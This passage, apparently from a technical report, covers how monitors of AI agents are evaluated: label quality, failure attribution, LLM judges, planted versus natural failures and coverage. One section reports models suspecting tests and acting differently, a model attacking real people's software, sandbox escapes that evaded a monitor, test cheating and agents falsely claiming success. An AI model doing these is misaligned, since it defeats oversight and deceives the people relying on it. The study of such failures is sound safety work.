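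The public MAST dataset contains more than 1,600 traces, far too many for six experts to label, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled them instead. The experts' kappa of 0.88 therefore does not apply to these labels. Compared with the experts' labels, o1's had a kappa of 0.77, a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.83. So for every 100 failure modes that the experts found, o1 found 77 and added about 16 that they had not marked. Because its total of 93 is close to the experts' 100, the dataset is more suitable for counting failure modes than for deciding whether a particular trace contains one.

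A MAST label also doesn't establish that the run failed. Cemri and colleagues report that verification failures are frequent even in successful runs, so a monitor that detected these failures perfectly would still flag many runs that succeeded.

Having experts read runs takes a lot of time. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three paid specialists annotated 289 runs. A run by a hand-built team of agents averaged 33 steps and took each specialist about 31 minutes. The whole project took about 346 hours.

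More readers don't always help. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors, where an annotator ignores the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle the case, and impossibility, where the data don't contain enough information to settle it. Retraining annotators can reduce errors, and better instructions can reduce ambiguity. The headphones trace is a case of impossibility because it doesn't show what happened to the refund, so ten careful readers could agree and still be wrong.

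### Naming the step at fault

To measure how early an alarm came, an evaluator also needs to know when the run went wrong. The Who&When benchmark includes 184 failed runs in which expert annotators each time named one decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success.

Some failures may not have such a step. In the headphones run, one annotator might blame step 3, because the agent could have checked the customer's card before requesting the refund. Another might blame step 4, because the agent promised the money without confirming the payment. The word "earliest" favours step 3, but only if both annotators think checking the card was the agent's job.

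Disagreement of this kind is normal, according to In and colleagues. Their three specialists independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure. Of the steps marked, all three specialists chose 16.2%, two chose 27.8%, and only one chose 56.1%. The specialists often disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, if an agent starts by writing code, someone who expects a web search first will see a mistake, but someone who accepts that approach will not.

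These figures don't directly refute Who&When, because marking every faulty step leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one. A single annotator with a low threshold can mark many steps that nobody else does. In and colleagues also deliberately gave their specialists no guidance on which strategy to treat as correct, so better instructions might remove some of the disagreement. *TrajAudit* (2026) suggests they would, since its two annotators followed a written guideline for finding the earliest decisive error in failed coding runs and reached a kappa of 0.78. They then corrected the chosen step and let the agent continue. The paper treats the result as support for the labels but acknowledges that it doesn't prove the step was the only cause.

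Annotators sometimes disagree about which step caused a failure because they are answering different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where the trouble began from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. An annotator looking for the first and one looking for the second can name different steps and both be right. Many runs also contain several mistakes. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, 81% of the 143 traces in the TRAIL benchmark have more than one annotated error, and the average is four.

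Published labels can hide disagreement between annotators. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators discussed difficult runs until everyone agreed. Discussion corrects careless mistakes, but because every final label is unanimous, users of the benchmark can't see which runs were hard to judge.

Labeling one step as decisive makes sense when an agent deletes a database, but it is closer to a convention when the agent drifts and gives up. It was closer to a convention for 89% of the τ-bench failures that Naagarajan and Streif replayed.

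*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) raises the more basic objection that someone who only reads a finished trace cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. The paper calls for researchers to restore the agent's situation partway through a run, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

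Restoring a situation is difficult, though, because a saved state can omit something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. When restored copies of a state started from the same random seed, they always agreed with one another. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator, and saving that too removed every divergence. The final outcome was the same in all 24 states throughout, so an outcome check would not have revealed the problem.

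An operator who only needs to know whether a run failed can avoid this dispute, because the answer doesn't depend on which step was at fault.

### A language model as the labeller

A judge is appealing because it is much faster than a specialist. A call took about four seconds in Advani's tests, and those tests are also the most detailed evidence on how good the judge's labels are.

Advani drew 295 runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in roughly equal numbers of false claims of success, admitted failures and real successes. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judged the runs under five conditions:

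- It read the whole run.
- It read the run without the agent's closing message.
- It read the whole run and worked through a checklist of five criteria.
- It saw only the customer's requests, the tool calls and the tool results.
- It went through the run turn by turn before deciding.

The judge answered whether the task was complete and gave a confidence between 0 and 1, which Advani converted into a failure score. Of the 25 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message was best at separating false claims from real successes, with an AUROC of 0.64. Its AUROC fell to 0.576 when it could read that message. The worst combination scored 0.458.

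The judges were also better at recognising failures that the agent admitted. Given one failed run with a false claim and another in which the agent admitted failure, they rated the second as more likely to have failed in roughly 70–82% of pairs. An operator who used them to label runs would collect mainly failures that the agent had already admitted, which least need a monitor.

Advani also reports that a simple word-based detector finds four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human review. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published precision and recall figures imply that false claims made up about 45% of the runs behind its result and about 7% of those behind the detector's. When 45% of the runs are false claims, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can find only 22% of the false claims. AUROC doesn't depend on the share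 of false claims, and the detector's is still clearly higher (0.83 against 0.64).

Judges do even worse when the labels are finer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had models assign error types to whole debates between agents. The models sometimes got the broad category right but struggled to trace an error to a particular turn or decide whether a later reply had repaired it.

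Some researchers combine the answers of several AI judges. For *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each named the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two of the three agreed on 346, and the other 384 went to manual review. This catches mistakes that only one judge makes, but if all three mistake the same misleading step for the root cause, the label will be wrong even though the judges were unanimous.

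### When the labeller and the monitor miss the same failures

Suppose that 100 runs failed, but the labeller recorded the 40 subtlest failures as successes. The monitor misses the same 40 and catches the rest. Its recall measured against the labels is 60 out of 60, or 100%, but its true recall is 60%. A larger test would not help, because with 1,000 failures the result would be 600 out of 600.

Suppose a better monitor catches the same 60 failures and 20 of the subtle ones. Its measured recall is also 100%, but its 20 extra catches count as false alarms under these labels. An operator who used the labels to compare the two monitors would pick the worse one.

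This is most likely when the labeller and the monitor use the same evidence. If one judge reads the headphones trace to label the run and another reads it to monitor the run, both see "request accepted" and a polite closing message. A human who reads only the trace has the same problem.

The GAIA study allows a rough estimate of how much recall drops when wrong answers count as failures. Li and colleagues' software issued warnings in 56 of the 67 runs that the study counted as failures, a recall of 84%. It also issued warnings in 27 of the 98 "usable" runs. If about 55 of those usable answers were wrong, there were 122 failures in total. The software caught at most 83 of them, or 68%, and only if all 27 warnings fell on wrong answers. If the warnings were equally likely on right and wrong answers, recall was about 58%. Both estimates extrapolate from only 30 checked answers, so they could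 be off by a good deal.

Training on flawed labels can produce the same effect. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids human judgement by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error, so that the faulty step is known. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, all by an agent that plays text games. Injecting the error also caused the agent's written reasoning to end at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which had not trained on the labels, identified it in 58.8%.

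Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7% on the original runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step and left the error in place, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while judges without that training lost at most 9. The fine-tuned models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which could not be seen from their scores on the original runs.

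An evaluator can check for such overlaps. Advani had a program sort failed runs by phrases in the closing message, such as "has been processed", and then trained detectors on the same text. The detectors might therefore have learned just the phrases. However, removing the 30 most informative terms lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a detector given everything except the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one given only that message. These results make it unlikely that the detectors were just reproducing the phrase list. A human read 200 of the labelled runs and agreed with the phrase list on 91.5% of them, while GPT-5 agreed with the human on 83.5%.

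### Correcting a failure rate for an imperfect labeller

Imperfect labels can still give a usable failure rate if somebody knows how often they are wrong. Two numbers describe the labeller. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and *specificity* is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. The runs labelled as failures are a mixture of failures it caught and successes it mislabelled:

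$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

$$\text{observed rate} = (1 - \text{specificity}) + \text{true rate} \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

and so

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

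Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 10% of runs as failures. The true rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Of 1,000 runs, about 67 are real failures. The labeller catches 53 of them and also marks 47 successes as failures, so nearly half of the runs it marks actually succeeded.

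The formula assumes that the labeller is better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. It also assumes that both numbers hold for the runs in question. A judge's sensitivity measured on last year's agent may overstate its sensitivity on a new agent that writes more confident closing messages. To estimate the two numbers, an operator has to establish the real outcomes of random samples from both the labelled failures and the labelled successes, and weight the samples by the size of each group. Reviewing only the labelled failures leaves the sensitivity unknown.

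When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the labeller's specificity. Suppose the operator estimates specificity from 200 runs known to be successes, and the labeller gets 190 of them right. The 95% interval for the specificity is then about 0.92 to 0.98, which gives a corrected failure rate of about 3% to 10%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

The correction also applies only to the rate. It doesn't identify the mislabelled runs, so it can't correct a monitor's measured recall. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 runs, a monitor catches 80% of real failures and raises false alarms on 10% of real successes, with errors unrelated to the labeller's. Of the 100 runs labelled as failures, it flags about 43 of the 53 real ones and 5 of the 47 mislabelled successes, so its measured recall is 47%. A monitor that copied the labeller would also have a true recall of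 80%, but its measured recall would be 100%. To tell these two monitors apart, the operator needs some runs with known real outcomes and recorded verdicts from both the labeller and the monitor.

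## Planted failures and failures that arise in use

Runs with known outcomes are hard to collect, and many testers therefore create their own. They break a tool, corrupt a document or change the agent's goal partway through a run, and then check whether the monitor raises an alarm. A failure that testers cause deliberately is a *planted failure*, and one that arises without their intervention is a *natural failure*.

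Planting failures takes less work than collecting natural ones. If an agent fails on 2% of its runs, collecting 100 natural failures takes about 5,000 runs, and someone has to work out what happened in each. Testers can plant 100 failures in 100 runs. They also know the step at which each failure began, so they can measure how late the alarm came without relying on annotators who may disagree. They can also switch off one detector to see which failures then go unnoticed. But they still have to check that each run failed, because an agent may notice a broken tool and work around it.

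*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests how well language models diagnose planted faults. The researchers planted ten types of fault in tool calls, model calls, messages between agents, and guardrails (filters that block forbidden inputs or outputs). They recorded each fault's type and location as ground truth and removed the markers that planting had left in the traces. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in 24.8% of cases, while guessing would score 10% if all types were equally common. Annotator error can't explain the low score, because the labels came from the planting and not from human annotators.

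### What the inference to natural failures assumes

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of planted failures. It will catch about 80% of natural ones if three premises hold:

- Planted failures of each kind look like natural failures of the same kind.
- The planted set contains the various kinds in roughly the proportions found in use.
- The agent behaves in the test as it would in use.

The objection to the first premise is that planted failures tend to be more obvious than those that arise in use. Abrupt changes of goal are easy to plant, and Dubey's main monitor caught 66–86% of them in four of five collections of runs. The study's monitors that score steps by how surprising they are all missed slow drift, in which each step is only slightly off course. Planting a fault can also leave an accidental mark, as in the text-game runs where the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected error.

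Results may not even carry over from one planted set to another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection, text hidden in a tool's output to give the agent new instructions. One detector caught 72% of the injections planted in one agent benchmark and 15% of those planted in another. The detector that did best on a third benchmark caught 2% of the injections in the first agent benchmark, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. False-alarm rates did carry over between the two agent benchmarks. This makes sense because they depend only on harmless tool outputs, which nobody had to invent.

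Software engineers have tried to make planted faults more natural. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) trains language models on 5,007 real bugs from released code to turn a correct function into a realistically faulty one. Testers of agents could do the same with recorded agent failures, but the records would include only failures that somebody had noticed, so they would contain few silent failures.

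The second premise matters because overall recall is an average over kinds of failure:

$$\text{recall in use} = \sum_{k} (\text{share of natural failures of kind } k) \times (\text{recall on kind } k)$$

In 874 of Dubey's planted runs, 561 failures changed the agent's behaviour and 313 changed only the data it received. A monitor without content signals caught 74% of the first group and 27% of the second, or 57% overall. If 90% of the failures that arise in use changed only the data, the same monitor would catch 32%, even if every planted failure were a perfect copy of a natural one.

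Testers can't always fix the proportions, because some kinds of failure are hard to plant. A fabrication, for example, is a number the agent makes up itself, so testers can't plant one by feeding the agent a false number. Dubey's live runs therefore contain no planted fabrications.

### What Dubey's monitors caught

Dubey's study covers 2,823 runs in 25 collections, and 770 of the runs used real tools with live agents. The agents ran on three small open models from the Qwen and Llama families and on Google's gemini-2.5-flash. Because the monitors learn only from healthy runs, they could not pick up the accidental marks of planting. This is how often the main monitor caught each class across nine collections of real agent runs:

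| Planted failure | What goes wrong | Share caught, by collection |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent keeps repeating itself | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Tool cascade | One tool error follows another | 0.17 to 1.00 |
| Goal drift | The agent turns to a different goal | 0.66 to 0.86 in four of five |
| Malformed data | A tool result arrives garbled | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document | A search returns the wrong text | 0.00 to 0.20 |

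The monitor caught at least 55% of tool cascades in seven of the nine collections, so the range makes its results look worse than they were. It did poorly on the failures in the last two rows because an agent that receives the wrong document usually keeps working normally. The same pattern appeared on ATBench, a benchmark Dubey did not build. There the monitor caught 51% of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

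Of 1,002 planted failures, 300 escaped both the monitor with memory and the one that judges each step separately. A combination of the two raised an alarm on only 1% of those 300.

Dubey then added nine signals computed from the content of tool results, such as whether a result is relevant to the query. Detection rose from 27% to 58% for the content failures and from 74% to 79% for the behavioural ones. The new signals had no effect in frameworks where the planted corruption left the recorded text unchanged.

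One of these signals, a simple test of shared vocabulary, perfectly separated the planted off-topic documents from the relevant ones. This suggests that the planted documents were easy to recognise. A wrong document that arises in use might be last year's returns policy, which shares nearly all its words with the current one.

Dubey also reports, with caution, results from simulated runs, in which the main monitor caught 71% of failures and raised false alarms on 4.4% of healthy runs. No language model took part, and Dubey had written the pattern of each failure into the data, so the result shows only that the monitor can find planted patterns.

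The simulation also assumed that an LLM judge, called when the monitor flagged a possible failure, would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy runs. When Dubey measured a real judge, gemini-2.5-flash, it caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. With the measured figures, the combined system achieved 43% of the detection of a judge that reads every step, down from 82% with the assumed figures. The real judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the runs with corrupted context.

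### The failures nobody planted

Dubey also collected 30 runs without planting anything. To get more failures, Dubey set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to a high value of 0.9. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent silently gave up, in three it made up a count, and in one it blended retrieved material into an answer that the material didn't support. Dubey had planted none of these kinds of failure in live runs, so the premise about proportions did not hold at all.

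The monitors, with their calibration unchanged from the planted failures, caught one of the three fabrications. That result is compatible with almost any true detection rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Over the whole set, their AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than chance. With only 11 failures and 19 successes, this could be bad luck, but another plausible reason is that an agent that gives up early leaves few steps over which a running total can build up.

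A five-line program did better on the seven runs where the agent gave up. It checks only whether the last step is empty or is a tool call with no answer after it. It caught all seven and raised no false alarms in the 30 runs.

When Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy runs at the same temperature, it still raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. The monitors' earlier exposure to healthy runs at a different temperature therefore does not fully explain their poor results. An agent at temperature 0.9 may also fail in ways that it would not at the setting its owner uses, so even these failures are only partly natural.

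Before collecting more data, Dubey committed to a plan for a separate study of fabrications that required at least ten cases. The 55 runs produced two, so Dubey makes no claim about detection. Pooling all 175 natural runs from this and a later experiment raised the number to nine, still below the minimum.

Another option is to provoke a failure by creating conditions in which the agent is likely to make something up on its own. Dubey obtained 26 fabrications this way. However, the provocation left only two healthy runs in the collection, so Dubey could not test the monitor on these fabrications, because it needed at least 15 healthy runs to learn what normal looked like.

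### A monitor calibrated on another model

Planted failures are useful for comparisons that keep the failures the same and change something else. Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B and then applied it to one running Llama-3.1-8B, with matching tasks, tools and planted faults. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated the monitor on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

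The failures were therefore quite detectable, but the monitor was wrongly calibrated for what a healthy run looks like. Switching from the 7B Qwen model to the 3B version also reduced the monitor to chance. The cause is less clear here, because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so failures in the smaller model may be hard to detect.

A monitor of this type measures distance from normal runs, so the agent must succeed in the same way in the test and in use, as well as fail in the same way. According to Dubey, the normal runs must come from the exact conditions in which the agent is used, including the temperature, the set of tools and the usual response times.

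### Checks that recompute the answer

Some of Dubey's detectors need no idea of a normal run. One adds up the figures in the tool results that the agent received and compares the sum with the total in its answer. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. Dubey compared these checks with the monitor on 120 natural runs at a temperature of 0.2, of which 57 had failed:

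| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, so these results favour the checks. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% and 93%, again without a false alarm. They also caught all 110 failures of an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, without recalibration, and all 26 provoked fabrications.

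A third check asks whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with planted context corruption. It flagged 218 runs, 215 of them within one step of the fault.

These results are strong, but they apply only to tasks where somebody knows which calls are required and the answer contains a total that a program can recompute. The headphones run would pass the first two checks, because the agent did call the payment service and $120 was the right amount. Dubey also concedes that no such check can detect a wrong but well-formed number in a tool's own reply. Detecting that requires an outside reference, such as the payment service's records.

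### Rolling back and trying again

The checks flagged 55 of the 57 failed runs. Dubey returned each of the 55 to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there, with different kinds of help:

| What the agent received | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing, just another attempt | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
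| The finding, with the figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |

The plain second attempt is the control. Without it, Dubey would have credited the repair with recoveries that were due to luck. Naming the failed check is the only kind of help that did significantly better than the control after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.0005, against a threshold of 0.01). Giving the agent the figures didn't help more, although 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any.

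Planted faults gave different results. In 25 live runs with five classes of planted fault, a retry fixed only goal drift, in four of five cases. When the testers had broken a tool, the agent got the same broken result again, and the software could at most stop early. It ended loops after 10 steps instead of 30. A study of repair that used only planted tool faults would have concluded that retrying hardly works, while one that used only natural arithmetic errors would have missed the cases where a retry fails because the tool is broken.

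### When the agent suspects a test

The remaining objection is that an agent may notice the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

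Given this figure, designers of staged tests can no longer assume that the agent takes the situation at face value. However, a model can consider a possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show what the model did differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, points out that the resulting error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

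A monitor is harder to test when the agent behaves well because it suspects a test. Suppose an agent would take an unauthorised action in 50 of 1,000 runs in ordinary use, but in 45 of those it suspects a test and holds back. The monitor catches four of the remaining five, and the testers report a recall of 80%. That figure covers only the five runs in which the agent still acted, and those actions may be the clumsiest. The testers don't know whether the monitor would catch the other 45, which will occur in ordinary use.

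An agent that misbehaves while thinking the situation isn't real has no reason to hide its misconduct, so it may be easier to catch than misconduct in real use. The agent's reasoning may also mention being tested, and a monitor that reads the reasoning could respond to those remarks, which would be rarer in ordinary work.

Tests that use planted tool faults are less affected when the agent suspects it is being tested. A payment service that drops requests will drop them whatever the agent suspects, although a suspicious agent may double-check more often. The problem is greatest for tests of unauthorised or deceptive actions, because the failure there is the agent's own choice.

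Researchers disagree about whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and the answer seems to depend on the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

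*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions for a correct and an incorrect objective. This suggests that an agent's guess about what the testers want is a greater danger than its suspicion that it is being tested.

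A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task that tempts agents to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, so the result is preliminary.

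Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found similar evidence. In 43% of the transcripts, auditors using tools to read the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, since nobody can correct a test result for the effect without knowing both.

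Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied an incident from July 2026, when an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack the software of real people during a security test at the institute. Those people had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

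Good behaviour is less trustworthy. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

### Ways round the problem

Testers can tell an agent to misbehave, which avoids the question of what it wants to do. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, describes such a test. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the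 escapes that needed the most complex actions.

The 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of ability, because a refusal contains nothing for the monitor to catch. But the figure measures how well the model can evade a monitor when told to, not how often it would try.

The other approach is to build the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They drew the conversations at random from real traffic, so the mix of situations was close to the real one. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as models do in production, and far less often than in traditional tests.

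Williams and colleagues then checked their forecasts of misbehaviour against what happened after release. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Predicting the actual frequency was harder. Overall, the replays did about as well as assuming that nothing had changed from the previous model, and they were closer on only 11 of 20 kinds.

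The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one, including tools whose output depends on the state of the outside world. An agent that handles refunds uses such tools all the time, and replaying its runs would require a copy of the payment service that fails in the same way as the original.

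## Coverage: which domains and kinds of failure a monitor can see

A test of a monitor is informative only about the kinds of failure included in the test. A monitor's *coverage* is the set of domains and kinds of failure on which tests have shown that it works. The clearest way to present coverage is a table with a row for each domain and a column for each kind of failure. Each cell holds the monitor's recall with its interval, "not tested", or "cannot be seen".

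Suppose the online shop plants failures in refunds and exchanges and gets these results (the numbers are invented, with 95% intervals):

| | Agent loops | Agent gives up early | Agent reads an outdated policy | Request dropped after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 57 of 60: 95% (86–98%) | 36 of 40: 90% (77–96%) | 0 of 20: 0% (0–16%) | cannot be seen |
| Exchanges | 38 of 40: 95% (83–99%) | 18 of 20: 90% (70–97%) | not tested | not tested |

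The monitor caught 149 of the 180 planted failures, or 83%. This average doesn't show that the monitor caught none of the outdated-policy failures, and three of the eight cells contribute nothing to the average. If the shop tested another 200 loops and the monitor caught 95% of them, the average would rise to 89%, although the monitor would be no better.

A cell can lack a number for three reasons. If the trace holds no evidence of the failure, the operator has to record more or look elsewhere. If the evidence exists somewhere the monitor doesn't read, the operator has to extend the monitor. More testing can fix the gap only if the number is missing because nobody has tested that combination.

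A low detection rate also needs explaining, because a monitor can miss different failures for different reasons. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right type of planted fault among its top three guesses in 34% of 250 runs. It was right in 24 of 25 runs with a tool error, 2 with a loop, 1 with a bypassed guardrail, and none with an oversized response that flooded the model's context. The model usually failed to name the loops even though the trace summary included a count of repeated calls. A bypassed guardrail, by contrast, leaves a forged "pass" that looks exactly like a real one unless the reader knows that the guardrail should have blocked the request.

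Each table applies to one agent, because a monitor can drop to chance performance on another model family, as Dubey's did. The rows also have to be narrow, since the monitor in *CURA* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer, catches no failures in some desktop applications.

### Failures that leave no evidence

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, measured how often faults leave evidence in software that AI agents have written. They had three models each build 200 online services from written specifications. They then injected 13 types of fault, such as killing a database, slowing the network or shifting the clock, and searched the logs for explicit evidence of each fault. The plan was 1,615 faults per model, but some of the services never ran:

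| Model | Services that ran | Share of all planned faults with a signal | Share among services that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 4.95% | 6.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.32% | 8.28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 13.99% | 20.62% |

The services logged plenty, but few entries concerned the fault. Across the three models, 27% of failures in an upstream service left a signal, compared with 8% of dead databases and 1% of wrong clocks. In one wrong-clock case, the log contained only ordinary requests with success codes. Guidance drawn from about 200 real repairs raised GPT-5.5's share of failures that left a signal to 13.62%, but the other two models gained less than three percentage points.

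These figures probably overstate how many harmful failures are invisible. Tao and colleagues counted injected faults, and some of those, such as extra load on a processor, may not have harmed any request. They also searched only logs, whereas ordinary server metrics would show a busy processor. These explanations fit a dead database less well, though. Agents call services like those in the study as tools, and if a service's reply shows no sign of a fault, the agent's trace won't either, so a better monitor of the trace can't detect it.

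Two runs with different faults can sometimes leave identical records, which proves that the record alone lacks the evidence to tell them apart. Zhu and Pu (2026) built such pairs in *TelemetrySuffBench*, with the fault beginning at a different step in each run. Two of the five models they tested named a step every time, even when instructed to name one only if the evidence supported it.

Zhu and Pu also show that a monitor's coverage depends on whether it has to detect a faulty run or find the step where the fault began. When they kept only fields that fit the OpenTelemetry standard, models still recognised nearly every faulty run, because a final check had recorded the failure in the trace. But the models found the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time.

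### Failures outside what the monitor reads

The personal-assistant system in *When Errors Become Narratives* runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends digests to its owner. Over eight weeks the owner documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated indicators stayed green:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system | 1 | A safeguard relied on a command that the production computer lacked |
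| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or diluted | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into an analysis of a "platform crisis" |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

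People found about 70% of these incidents by reading the system's output, while thousands of tests passed. Tests found almost none because the corpus contains only silent incidents, and a failure that a test caught never became one. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner, and the corpus can't include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) labelled 24 incidents from the same system, including two newer ones, to check how many a monitor could catch by reading the delivered content as a person would. Three were within reach, five were partly within reach, and 16 were out of reach, so even a perfect monitor of this kind could catch at most a third of them. The 16 included jobs that never ran and processes that died, which left no text for the monitor to judge.

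This is surprising given the 70% that people found, but part of the reason is probably that people also notice what is missing. One complaint in the corpus was that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. A monitor that reads only output can't detect a job that never ran, because the job leaves nothing to read. The exact split is uncertain because the owner and an AI assistant assigned the labels, without independent annotators.

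A monitor can also miss failures in runs that produce an answer if it reads too little of the run. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested agents that answer questions about building sensors. In 123 of 216 failed runs (57%), the final answer passed its check but the agent failed another requirement, such as querying the right sensor or completing a follow-up. Whether a correct answer from a faulty procedure counts as a failure depends on the operator, but a monitor that reads only the answer cannot tell these runs from successful ones.

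*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) found similar gaps in checks that agents write themselves. In five domains, an agent wrote a program to do a task and checks meant to raise an alarm if the program's assumptions stopped holding. The program then ran without the agent. The researchers changed the environment and counted a failure whenever the program's score fell below half its normal level.

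They compared the program's own checks with two outside monitors. An outcome rule raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half the usual level. A general monitor learned the normal range of many recorded quantities from 20 healthy episodes. This is the recall for programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| Domain | Failures | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
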